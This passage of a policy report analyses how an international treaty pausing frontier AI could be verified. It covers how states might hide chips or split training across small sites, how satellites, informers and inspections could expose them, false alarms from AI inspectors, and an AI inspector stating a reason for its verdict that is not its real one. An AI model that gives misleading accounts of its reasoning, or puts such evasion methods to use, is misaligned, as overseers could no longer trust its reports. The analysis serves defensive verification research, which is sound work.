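Even the smallest of these projects could exceed the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP in under four days. The largest could perform about 2 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that the first model to pass 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Other assumptions would give the hidden chips even higher totals. In a calculation about a possible national AI project, Epoch AI equates 27 million H100-equivalents running for 100 days with 3 × 10^29 FLOP, almost four times as much computation per chip as the table assumes.

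A covert project with about 700,000 H100-equivalents would have roughly the computing power that a leading company had 18 months ago. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had about 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later. If it grew at a steady rate, it passed 700,000 in about May 2025.

A strict limit on AI development requires a better search for covert projects than a loose one. In a race, the declared developers would keep pulling further ahead of a covert project, but under a limit they slow down or stop while it continues. In the discussion after the AI Futures Project released its Plan A scenario, one of the scenario's authors argued that a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little while declared AI systems kept improving, but might gain a great deal if everyone else had shut down. He imagined such a project making its methods 10 or 100 times more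 efficient during a long pause, until it was a few years from automating AI research.

Plan A calculates that a state hiding 1.5% of the world's computing power would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Chip wear supports this. A critic in the same discussion thought that most chips break after about five years. If the hidden stock of 700,000 chips declined steadily to zero over five years, it would supply 1.75 million chip-years in total, and OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could supply almost as much in one year. However, MIRI knows of no good estimates of how fast chips wear out, and smugglers might replace the worn-out ones.

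The decade also depends on algorithms improving slowly. Epoch AI considers a tenfold gain each year most likely when nobody restrains research. At that rate, two years of progress would let the hidden chips do the work of 100 times as many. Plan A tries to slow this progress, but it also requires companies to publish their research, which would give the covert project whatever they discovered.

### Training spread over many small sites

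An evader could split thousands of chips into groups just under the draft treaty's registration limit of 16 H100-equivalents, let each group train on its own share of the data, and combine the results over the internet. The draft forbids this, but a government that found one group would have trouble proving what the group was for.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) calls this a loophole and describes a change to close it. The draft had relied on slow connections, since developers normally need far faster links than a home or office has. After a colleague of the drafters simulated training over the internet, extrapolating from published experiments, MIRI added a memory limit. The draft now also requires owners to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of the fast memory attached to AI chips, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI expects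 this to nearly double the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and to require five times as many sites.

An evader would then need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one. MIRI thinks it highly unlikely that such a project would avoid both leaks and detection by foreign intelligence. Inspectors also have an advantage in practice so far, since the largest decentralised training run has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, according to Astral Codex Ten. It also reports Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers.

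The argument is weaker for smaller violations. If slow connections between sites didn't reduce efficiency, 57 sites with 16 H100s each could do 10^25 FLOP in a year, ten times the treaty's cap. Real connections would reduce it, so the project would need more sites, perhaps several times as many, but an intelligence service could plausibly staff a few hundred sites with people it trusts. The resulting model would fall well short of today's frontier. Whether that matters depends on whether the cap is low because training with 10^24 FLOP is dangerous now or because it leaves a margin for better methods later.

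### Research too small to see

Barnett's study of past innovations showed that hidden research needs far fewer chips than hidden training. A MIRI writer concludes from the study that chip controls alone would block only about a third of such research. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of eight H100s in the world.

One critic of Plan A thinks researchers will probably discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, in which case guarding the giant data centres would achieve little. Investigators could then look only for the people involved, since a secret project wouldn't need many chips. Another commenter replied, without giving a source, that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If so, a secret team would need a large stock of hidden chips to get much out of its ideas, and investigators could search for the chips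 as well.

Tracking top researchers might be feasible while people still do the work. According to a guess from MIRI, if the 500 most important researchers stopped working on frontier AI, algorithms would improve at about a third of the present rate. An intelligence service could check on 500 named people. But a government could train new researchers in secret, and AI systems may soon do most of the research.

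Others have suggested that the parties run a closely supervised "shadow" project, with only as many chips as they think a cheater could hide, to learn what a covert team might have achieved. MIRI's writer is undecided about this. The project would reduce the parties' uncertainty in a pause that lasted decades, but it would also involve some of the research the agreement is meant to prevent.

### Looking from outside

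A state can monitor another from outside without permission. Arms-control treaties call this national technical means, and treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START also forbade the parties to interfere with such monitoring.

Judging by OpenAI's fleet, a project with 700,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 780 megawatts, the same as 600,000 American homes. Infrared satellites can detect the waste heat from a site that size. Wasil and colleagues list countermeasures such as building underground, releasing heat into a large body of water or putting the data centre beside a power station. A state could also split the project into 70 sites of about 11 megawatts each, which would look much more like ordinary industry, but it would then have to hide the staff, deliveries and cables at all 70.

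Civilians can already find many AI data centres without inside access. Epoch AI's researchers study satellite images, building permits and local legal documents, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that its dataset, built from public information, covered 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputers. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI computing power. Epoch AI has also analysed a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia and estimates that it has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest.

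These figures measure how well a small team can find sites whose owners mostly aren't hiding them. A spy agency would have better satellites, but its targets would have no public permits. Nobody has published a test of how often analysts find a data centre that a government is trying to hide.

Trade, financial and electricity records could also help reveal secret projects. Wasil and colleagues suggest comparing chip imports with the needs of a country's declared sites, and asking banks to report unusual purchases of AI hardware. In the early 2010s, a single report of unusual transactions from an American bank exposed an international bribery scheme, and the authorities seized more than $100 million. Economists have likewise used electricity consumption to question China's reported growth. These methods work best against companies, because a government can pay through front companies and falsify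 its own customs and power statistics.

AI helps most by reducing how much material analysts must examine. Suppose a country has 100,000 large industrial buildings, five of which hide parts of a covert project. Software that flags 90% of the hidden sites and 1% of the innocent buildings would produce about 1,000 false leads. If a separate check of electricity use clears 95% of the false leads and keeps 80% of the real ones, analysts are left with about 50 innocent buildings and, on average, 3.6 real sites, few enough to examine by hand. These rates are invented. A state that knew how the software worked would design its buildings to avoid being flagged.

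A sealed AI inspector could search records that governments won't share. A state could load its grid, customs and property data, and the system would report only the large power users whose consumption the data don't explain. This would help catch a company hiding from its own government, but it would be less useful if the government itself were cheating, because the government supplies the data and could falsify it.

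AI also helps the side hiding a project. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article on the CIA's website, predicts that AI will greatly increase disinformation and fabrication. It also predicts that cheaper technical collection will make human sources more valuable, partly because they can confirm what that collection finds. The Institute for Progress recommends that American intelligence agencies develop their own means of monitoring AI computing, which would not depend on a rival's consent.

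### People who know

Suppose a covert project has 1,000 staff and each has a 0.1% chance of informing in any given year. The chance that at least one of them informs is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%, in one year and 95% over three years, which makes large secret projects look unlikely to stay hidden.

The calculation assumes that each person decides independently, which is unlikely. Staff on a secret project go through the same vetting, face the same punishments and often share the same beliefs about why the work matters. Suppose that in nine projects out of ten, security is so good that nobody ever informs, and that in the tenth each person has a 1% chance of informing each year. The average is still 0.1% per person a year, but at most 10% of projects will ever have an informer, however long they run.

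The Soviet biological weapons programme is a sobering precedent. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972, then set up Biopreparat, an organisation that developed them behind a civilian front. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, whose deaths Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but little idea of the scale until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, reached the United States in 1992 and described much more.

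If 30,000 people worked on the Soviet programme for 15 years before one of them exposed it, the yearly chance per person was about 1 in 450,000. At that rate, a project with 1,000 staff would have a 0.2% chance each year of being exposed by one of them. Soviet scientists could rarely travel, and few could have counted on reaching a foreign government safely. AI researchers today have more contact abroad, but a government could cut off that contact for the few it recruits.

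Iraq kept its nuclear weapons programme secret for about a decade. When the air war began in January 1991, the American target list included two nuclear sites, and inspectors later found more than twenty. Uncovering the programme took a military defeat, a defector who described the equipment, and inspectors with the right to go almost anywhere. American and British intelligence made the opposite mistake before the 2003 invasion, when they concluded that Iraq still had banned weapons.

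Governments can improve their odds of finding secret projects by making it safer and more profitable to inform. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites the US financial regulator, the SEC, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The paper adds that governments could promise asylum to informers and their families. It also suggests interviewing researchers and officials, and running sting operations in which agents pose as recruiters for a secret project to find out who would join or sell them chips. It lists lie detectors too, although scientists have not shown that they are reliable for screening.

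A foreign government also has to believe the informer, and it may suspect that a defector is exaggerating to earn a reward or that the rival sent him.

### Challenge inspections

A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a site that another party suspects. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand one at any facility in any other member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power.

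An accuser has good reasons to hesitate before requesting an inspection. The request might reveal what its spies know, an inspection that found nothing would embarrass it, and the accused could demand an inspection in return. The right to request inspections may still have deterred some violations, but nobody knows whether it would work in a crisis.

Challenge inspections under the convention could expose a hidden data centre much more easily than hidden research. The inspected state can take up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site. In that time it could erase every log and move a few servers, but it would struggle to remove 10,000 chips, their cooling equipment and an 11-megawatt power supply without anyone noticing. A member might also persuade the convention's governing council to stop an inspection, which takes a three-quarters vote within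 12 hours. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches instead.

MIRI's draft would also allow random inspections, which would not require an accuser to reveal any intelligence. Suppose analysts have narrowed their search to 54 buildings, of which four are covert. Twenty random inspections a year would have an 85% chance of reaching at least one of the four, compared with almost no chance if they were spread across the original 100,000 buildings.

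### How long the search has

Suppose satellites, chip records, financial traces, informers and intercepted communications each have a 20% chance of exposing a covert project in a given year. If the five are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%.

Whether that is enough depends on how long the project needs. If Plan A is right that a cheat would need more than a decade, the project would almost certainly be discovered. But the 700,000-chip project in the table could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 4.7 days, with only about a 1% chance of being discovered in that time. If one such run were enough to produce a dangerous model, the other parties would have to find the project earlier, while it was acquiring chips, building facilities and hiring staff. If these preparations took a year, the other parties would have a 67% chance of finding it before the run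 began.

A state with excellent security would defeat several of the five methods at once. If there is a 30% chance that a rival can keep a secret as well as the Soviet Union did, the chance of discovering a secret project is 47% in the first year and never rises much above 70%.

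## Judging an alarm and settling a dispute

An alarm shows only that a record, a building or a shipment looks suspicious. Before a government acts on an alarm, the parties have to work out how likely it is that a violation occurred, and persuade each other. When violations are rare, most alarms will be false, even if the inspector seldom makes a mistake.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose AI inspectors check 10,000 records a year at declared sites, and ten of those records conceal violations. The inspectors catch 95% of violations and wrongly flag 1% of compliant records. On average they catch 9.5 of the ten violations, but they also flag about 100 of the 9,990 compliant records. Only about 9% of the roughly 109 alarms are therefore real.

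An alarm from these inspectors is probably false, even though they are right about 99% of the records they read. There are 999 innocent records for every violation, so wrongly flagging 1% of them produces about ten false alarms for every violation. If both states are complying, every alarm is false.

A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. If another inspector with the same error rates examines the 109 alarms, it confirms about nine real ones and one false one, so about 90% of the confirmed alarms are real.

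Most of this gain disappears if both inspectors tend to make the same mistakes. An unusual but legal way of compressing a model, for instance, might look like banned research to both. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The correlation among human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. The table applies these correlations to the 109 alarms.

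| Correlation between the two inspectors' errors | Real alarms confirmed | False alarms confirmed | Share of confirmed alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 11 | 45% |
| 0.3 | 9 | 31 | 23% |
| 0.77 | 9 | 77 | 11% |

Forecasting is a different task from inspection, and newer models may behave differently, so 0.77 is only a rough guide. But better models may make the problem worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models share more errors when they are more accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that models' mistakes become more similar as capability rises, and suggests that using different architectures may not be enough to prevent this. An American and a Chinese AI inspector therefore might not make independent errors.

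The parties can make the second check more independent by using a different kind of test. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), a paper on AI systems that review AI-written code, points out that a reviewer given only the code has nothing to compare it against. An inspector that only rereads a flagged record has the same problem. Re-running the work, comparing it with power readings or interviewing the engineer who wrote the code would add evidence that the AI inspector did not have.

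Requiring more confirmations also means missing more real violations. Requiring two independent checks to both report a violation catches 90% of violations, and requiring three catches 86%. In the example from Coe and Vaynman's model, cheating stopped being worthwhile only when the detection rate reached 87.5%, so requiring a third check would make it worthwhile again.

### Where to set the threshold

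An AI inspector can score each record, and the parties choose the score that triggers an alarm. The rates below are invented, but any inspector faces a similar trade-off.

| Setting | Violations caught | Innocent records flagged | Alarms a year | Share real | Violations missed a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 99% | 5% | 509 | 2% | 0.1 |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 109 | 9% | 0.5 |
| Strict | 80% | 0.1% | 18 | 44% | 2 |

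A false alarm wastes investigators' time and may expose an innocent laboratory's secrets. After many false alarms, officials stop taking alarms seriously, and hawks on the accused side gain an argument for leaving the agreement. A missed violation could let a dangerous project finish, and a state that expects to escape detection is more likely to start one.

The parties can escape part of this trade-off by requiring more certainty for more serious steps. Suppose that failing to act on a real violation costs *M* and that taking a step against an innocent state costs *F*. If *p* is the probability that the alarm is real, the step is worth taking when

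*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

Suppose *M* is 1,000. Automatically rechecking an innocent record does perhaps 1 unit of harm, so a recheck is worthwhile whenever *p* is above 0.1%. If a false public accusation does 250 units of harm, an accusation is worthwhile only when *p* is above 20%. If wrongly punishing a state does 3,000 units of harm because it wrecks the agreement, punishment is worthwhile only when *p* is above 75%.

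A single alarm in the example has a 9% chance of being real, which justifies a recheck but not an accusation. If an independent second check confirms the alarm, the chance rises to 90%, which justifies all three steps. With a correlation of 0.77, however, a confirmed alarm is only 11% likely to be real, and a government that treated the second check as independent would probably punish an innocent state.

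Jonathan Tucker, a specialist in chemical and biological weapons, reached a similar conclusion from studying one Cold War accusation. In *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy* (2001), he suggests that expressing concern or asking for an intrusive inspection should require the standard of a civil lawsuit, that the claim is more likely true than not. He thinks evidence meant to persuade other governments to impose sanctions should come close to what a criminal trial requires.

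### Why an AI's verdict is easy to contest

A human inspector can back up an accusation with a photograph or a soil sample, but an AI inspector may be unable to show its evidence without revealing what the sealed environment was protecting. Baker and colleagues point out that a test could release more than a yes-or-no answer. A model's weights or a full dataset take up terabytes, so a short explanation could not leak them, but a few kilobytes could reveal an algorithm. The problem is worst under a research ban, because if the violation is a new training method, explaining why it is banned may teach the method to the rival.

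A language model that reports a violation might also give the wrong reason for its verdict, because it generates the explanation as further text, which need not describe the computation behind the verdict. Engineers can test for this. Suppose the inspector's stated reason for flagging an experiment is an unfamiliar way of adjusting weights. Engineers can replace that method with an approved one and run the inspector again. If it still reports a violation, the stated reason was not the real one, or at least not the only one.

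The accused state can claim that someone tampered with the AI inspector. The natural reply is to rerun the same program on the same records and show that the verdict is the same, but AI models do not give identical answers by default. Many choose words partly at random, and some process an input differently depending on which other inputs arrive with it. Even the order in which a chip adds rounded numbers can change the result. Baker and colleagues list remedies for all of these problems, such as recording the random choices, fixing the groups of inputs and using whole-number arithmetic. The parties would have to build them in before the first alarm.

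A repeatable verdict can still be biased, because an AI inspector trained to treat Chinese code as suspect will do so every time. The best defence is a record of how often the inspector flagged innocent files from each country in tests that both sides helped prepare. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the American files and 4% of the Chinese ones, Beijing has a good case that it is biased.

Two AI inspectors can also disagree. If each government's inspector read all 10,000 records in the example and their errors were independent, they would disagree about roughly 199 records a year, and on average one of those would conceal a violation. Each government could cite its own inspector in each case.

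### Work that the rules did not foresee

Some disputes will be about what the rules mean, even when everyone agrees on what a laboratory did. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters. Its definition of frontier methods excludes those that leave a trained model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting. If a laboratory froze its model and let it build up a large library of notes and software tools for its own use, the system might become much more capable without any training run. An AI inspector would correctly report that the laboratory had complied, but the rival government would object strongly.

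The draft's whitelist prevents many disputes about larger runs that change the parameters, because a new technique is forbidden until the parties add it to the list. It also blocks harmless techniques while the technical body considers them. The drafters accept that an entirely new approach to AI would probably require updating the agreement.

When work fits neither the permitted nor the banned categories, an inspector could answer "unclear" instead of accusing the laboratory of a violation. The parties would then decide whether to allow this kind of work in future, without punishing the laboratory for work done before the decision. They would need a deadline, because otherwise the laboratory could keep using a doubtful method for as long as the discussion lasted.

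### A procedure in stages

A dispute procedure should settle easy cases with little effort and expose secrets only when simpler steps have failed. Baker and colleagues outline escalating responses to ambiguous findings, from a request for clarification to a closer investigation and then to wider human access. The table adds steps for a panel, a political decision and a deadlock, and gives illustrative time limits.

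| Stage | What happens | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic recheck | The sealed system runs the inspector again, then tests the same records in a different way | 1 |
| Request for clarification | The inspected state explains the records in private and may supply more | 3 |
| Limited human access | Inspectors take more samples and interview staff, and a few named people read the flagged records | 5 |
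| Joint technical panel | Experts from both states and from neutral countries estimate how likely a violation is | 7 |
| Political commission | The governments agree on a remedy or declare a breach | 5 |
| Rule for unclear evidence | Consequences agreed in advance follow if the commission has not decided | 0 |

These stages take 21 days. In the earlier example of a verification standard, the violator still needed about 23 days to finish the run when the alarm came, so the parties would have about two days left to stop it.

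They could gain time with what Baker and colleagues call a precautionary pause, in which the inspected state switches off the suspected cluster during the investigation. The $3.1 billion cluster in the earlier cost example loses about $2.1 million in value a day, so a 21-day pause would cost about $45 million. Pausing a cluster of that size for each of the 109 alarms would cost nearly $5 billion a year. Pausing only for the ten alarms that remained after an independent second check would cost about $450 million a year. The automatic recheck should therefore come before any pause.

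Baker and colleagues suggest that human access start with the inspected state's own employees who already work on the material. These employees can't leak anything new to their employer, but they may be loyal to it. If their answers don't settle the matter, people from the verifying state may have to read the code, which would remove the protection that the AI inspector offered. Both governments should agree beforehand on how many people may read it and what they may report. A closer investigation also takes the owner's time and money, which gives honest owners a reason to keep clear records.

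Daley recommends a jointly trusted panel for sensitive technical assessments and a rapid process for challenges, but he does not say whom the parties would trust to judge ambiguous evidence. Past practice favours a neutral body. Of the 99 past arrangements that Chennery and colleagues catalogued, 13 had inspectors check a disputed claim. International bodies did the checking in nine of those 13, although they ran only 21% of all 99. The numbers are small, and two rivals may still insist on sending their own experts. The panel should give a probability and any dissenting views, because a forced yes or no would hide how much doubt remained.

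The political commission can deadlock. In the draft treaty, an Executive Council approves challenge inspections by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China. Under that wording, either country could block an inspection of its own sites. By contrast, an inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it. A limit between two rivals needs a similar default, because the accused country will always have one of the two votes.

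The parties also need a rule for evidence that stays unclear. They could distinguish two situations:

- If the accused state refused access or lost the records, the refusal counts as a breach. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear non-proliferation practice already allows inspectors to presume the worst from a refusal to cooperate.
- If the state cooperated fully and doubt remains, it keeps its rights under the agreement but accepts more frequent sampling at that site for, say, six months.

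Without the second provision, a state could commit a series of small violations and escape each time for lack of proof. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties to prevent this. The number of unclear cases is also evidence. In the example, two independent checks produce about one confirmed false alarm a year. If that is the normal rate, an honest state has a 0.4% chance of five or more in a year. However, five alarms about the same unusual programming style might all come from one flaw in the inspector, so the panel would have to check whether the alarms were independent.

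### How earlier treaties handled doubt

The closest parallel to a false alarm from a good detection system is the 1997 seismic event near Novaya Zemlya, Russia's Arctic nuclear test site. On 16 August, instruments recorded a small tremor of magnitude 3.5. American satellites had also detected activity at the site that looked like preparations for a nuclear test. Four days later, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright formally accused Russia of a probable underground explosion, according to *False Accusations, Undetected Tests and Implications for the CTB Treaty* (van der Vink, Park and colleagues, 1998).

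The tremor had occurred under the sea, about 130 kilometres from the site. By coincidence, the epicentre and the test site were almost equally far from the Finnish station that American analysts relied on. Van der Vink and colleagues blame the analysts for leaving out other stations' data, which would have placed the tremor offshore within hours. The activity at the site was probably preparation for experiments without a nuclear yield, which the test-ban treaty allows.

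The technical question was easy, but the US government was slow to accept the answer. *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty* (Richards and Kim, 1997) found that a prototype international data centre had located the tremor automatically about an hour after it happened. Yet American officials still called the event unresolved in late September. According to *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation*, some officials and scientists blamed the delay partly on the reluctance of the CIA and senior policymakers to admit a mistake. In November, more than two months after the tremor, the CIA announced that it was almost certainly not nuclear, but said experts could not be certain from the seismic data whether it was an explosion or an earthquake. Independent scientists settled the case using open data, but they could not settle a dispute over an AI inspector's findings this way because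 its records would be sealed.

On 22 September 1979, an American Vela satellite, built to detect nuclear tests, recorded a double flash over the South Atlantic that is still unexplained. *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* (Burr and Cohen, 2016) describes how two groups of experts reached opposite conclusions. A CIA panel found the signals consistent with a nuclear explosion. A few months later, a White House panel under Jack Ruina, an engineering professor, concluded that the event was probably not nuclear and suggested that sunlight had reflected off a small meteoroid near the satellite. One of its members called this a "scotch verdict", after the Scottish courts' finding of "not proven".

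The satellite was more than two years past its design life, and no one found fallout. But an official at the Defense Intelligence Agency thought that underwater sound recordings pointed to a nuclear test, and called the White House report a "whitewash". He had reason to distrust the report, because Israel was a leading suspect and confirming a test might have wrecked the peace treaty President Carter had just brokered between Egypt and Israel. Burr and Cohen believe it was a test, and a 2017 study described in *The Vela Incident* also found the signal consistent with one. The dispute stayed open because investigators had one doubtful instrument, no access to a site and no panel that everyone considered neutral.

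The "yellow rain" accusations relied on evidence that had passed through many hands. In September 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union of supplying fungal toxins that its allies used in Laos and Cambodia. Refugees had described a toxic yellow liquid falling from aircraft, and an American laboratory had found the toxins in leaf samples. United Nations experts could not settle the matter because Laos and Vietnam refused to let them visit the alleged attack sites.

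Tucker describes how the physical evidence weakened. A US Army laboratory tested more than 80 samples and found none of the toxins, though the toxins might have broken down in storage. Other scientists found that the yellow spots consisted largely of pollen and closely resembled honeybee droppings, which swarms release in showers. Refugees had collected many of the samples with no secure record of who handled them, and interviewers had asked leading questions. American officials said they had compelling secret evidence but would not release it, so critics refused to take their word. When Tucker wrote, 20 years later, the US government had still not withdrawn the charge.

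Cryptographic fingerprints would prevent some of these problems, but they would not help with secret evidence. Other governments that received only a verdict of "violation" would have to take it on trust, as American officials asked them to do in 1981.

The main fact in the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar was easy to see. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built one deep inside Siberia and said it was for tracking objects in space. The treaty had set up a Standing Consultative Commission where the two governments could raise doubts about compliance. According to the U.S. government's *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988), Washington had pressed the case there and through other channels for more than five years without success.

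Everard writes in *Arms Control Discourse* that the Reagan administration heavily downplayed the commission's role during its first term, and that public accusations of cheating made useful discussion harder. But a better technical discussion would probably not have helped much, because Moscow already knew that the radar contradicted the treaty. A Soviet official conceded this in an internal note in December 1986.

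A commission can clear up misunderstandings, but it can't make a government admit something it has decided to deny. Pressure and a new foreign policy changed Moscow's position. Washington refused to conclude new arms agreements while the radar stood. In 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev offered to turn it into an international space research centre, and in October 1989 his foreign minister admitted the violation and announced that the radar would come down, according to Asia Times. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* quotes the minister calling it an "open violation".

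Syria's case lasted even longer. In 2007 Israel bombed a building in the eastern desert that it said was a secret reactor. Syria levelled the site and never fully answered the questions of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In 2011 the agency's board found Syria in breach of its obligations and reported it to the UN Security Council (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*). Little changed for the next 13 years.

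The government of Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. Samples taken that year had shown particles of man-made uranium at a related site, and in June 2025 the new president gave inspectors unrestricted access, according to the Arms Control Association (2025). They eventually confirmed the reactor and found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 of them in fuel rods. In September 2026 the board closed the case by consensus, although the British representative still wanted to know where the material came from (Farrey, 2026, *Syria*). The board had been able to find a breach without seeing all the evidence because Syria had a legal duty to declare its nuclear sites and answer questions, but what had happened was settled only after the government changed.

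In Iran, the facts have become harder to establish over time because inspectors lost access. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium before the United States and Israel bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Inspectors have not returned to those sites, and Murphy (2026), in *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*, reports that nobody outside Iran knows how much remains. A break in the records of an AI data centre could have the same effect. Once a cluster has run unobserved for a month, inspectors who visit later can count the chips but can't tell what they computed.

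None of these governments settled its dispute within the 21 days that the staged procedure allows, and the quickest took more than two months. The comparison may be too harsh, because their treaties had no such deadlines. Only the Novaya Zemlya case was mainly a technical problem, and even there officials took much longer than the scientists. Faster analysis would not have shortened the other disputes much.

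### Whether AI inspectors would mean fewer disputes

Supporters can argue that AI inspectors would remove several causes of past disputes. The inspectors would apply the same test to both countries and keep a fixed record of what they examined, and their error rates would be known before the first accusation. Officials could repeat a test overnight instead of waiting months for a laboratory.

AI inspectors would examine far more material than human teams. A human team that checks 200 records a year and wrongly flags 1% raises two false alarms. An AI inspector that checks 10,000 records with the same error rate raises 100. To match the human team's two false alarms, it would need an error rate of 0.02%. AI could also help an accused government write hundreds of pages of plausible technical explanation, which the panel would have to answer before its deadline.

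In seismology, van der Vink and colleagues predicted that more sensitive networks would detect more small earthquakes near nuclear test sites, and so cause more coincidences like the one in 1997. But the extra stations also supplied the data that showed the 1997 accusation was wrong. More monitoring can therefore cause more alarms but leave fewer lasting disputes, if the additional evidence can show which alarms are false.

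Both sides can often settle a dispute over a compute cap by re-running the work, counting the chips and comparing the power readings, so AI inspectors would probably shorten many of these disputes. Disputes over a research ban are harder to settle, because re-running an experiment confirms what the laboratory did but not whether the rules forbid it. AI inspectors would find many more borderline experiments than human inspectors could, and people would have to argue about each one, so there would probably be more disputes unless the parties used a clear list of approved methods.

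Before relying on the inspectors, governments could test the system at real data centres for a year, without penalties. They could count how many alarms the automatic recheck cleared, how many required people to read secret records and how many the panel could not resolve. If dozens remained unresolved even when everyone was cooperating, the system would not be ready for use between hostile governments.

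## Responding to a proven violation

In January 1961, during negotiations over how to inspect a nuclear test ban, the American strategist Fred Iklé pointed out in his *Foreign Affairs* article "After Detection—What?" that inspection alone does not deter cheating. A government that wants to cheat also considers what the other side would do if it found out. It may reasonably expect very little, because responding is expensive, can start a crisis, and requires leaders to admit that a treaty they signed has failed.

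An AI agreement would have the same gap between verification and enforcement. If the inspectors raised an alarm, the panel confirmed it, and even neutral countries agreed that a state had broken the limit, that state would still keep its chips, its staff and perhaps a finished model until somebody acted.

### How likely a response has to be

Suppose a state gains *g* if it cheats successfully and loses *c* if the others catch and punish it. Let *d* be the chance that they detect the violation and *r* the chance that they respond once they have detected it. Cheating is then worth (1 − *dr*)*g* − *drc* on average, and the state will comply only if

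*dr* ≥ *g* / (*g* + *c*).

If *g* is 10 and *c* is 30, *dr* has to be at least 25%. If inspectors catch 90% of violations but the other parties respond to only 20% of those, *dr* is 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%. Catching every violation would raise it only to 20%. If inspectors still caught 90%, a 28% chance of response would be enough.

The gain from a violation may be much larger in AI. If *g* is 90 and *c* is still 30, *dr* has to be at least 75%, and even 90% detection with an 80% chance of response gives only 72%. Coe and Vaynman's model avoids this problem by assuming that detection always ends the agreement, which amounts to setting *r* at 100%.

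The formula also assumes that the response takes away whatever the violator gained. If the violator keeps its gain and only pays a penalty, the condition becomes *dr* ≥ *g*/*c*. That threshold is 33% when *g* is 10 and 300% when *g* is 90, so in the second case no amount of detection or resolve would deter the violation.

### Four violations and what followed

In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the INF Treaty banned. Russia denied it. When the United States later named the missile, the 9M729, Russia replied that its range fell just short of the treaty's 500-kilometre limit. The United States complained through diplomatic channels, restricted trade with two Russian companies in 2017 and began research on a missile of its own. Russia meanwhile deployed several battalions of the 9M729. The United States left the treaty in August 2019, five years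 after its accusation. Leaving allowed it to build similar missiles, but Russia kept its own, and in 2025 Ukraine accused Russia of firing them at Ukrainian targets.

Detection worked well in North Korea's case. In 1992, IAEA samples suggested that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. In February 1993, the agency demanded a special inspection of two sites that it thought held the waste. North Korea refused and said it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The UN Security Council urged it to comply but imposed no sanctions. In 1994, the United States considered bombing the reactor, at the risk of a war that could have devastated Seoul, and then negotiated. North Korea froze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors, and the deal put off the disputed inspection for years. The freeze lasted until 2002. North Korea then expelled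 the inspectors, and it tested a bomb in 2006. Eight years without new plutonium was a real achievement, but the deal did not restore compliance.

Syria gave up more. In August 2013, rockets carrying sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and President Obama threatened air strikes. Within 24 days of the attack, the United States and Russia agreed on a plan for Syria to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and surrender its arsenal. The last of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals left the country the following June. But Syria had not declared everything, and in 2017 its aircraft dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the airbase they had used. A chlorine attack a year later brought more strikes. Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN investigation that assigned blame for the attacks, and the convention's members did not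 suspend Syria's vote until 2021.

In Iran, the response to a proven violation interrupted the inspections. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel began bombing the next day, in an operation prepared long before the vote, and the United States joined nine days later. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Inspectors are still shut out of the bombed sites, and in the latest quarter they visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. They have lost track of highly enriched uranium that, by the agency's measure, would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

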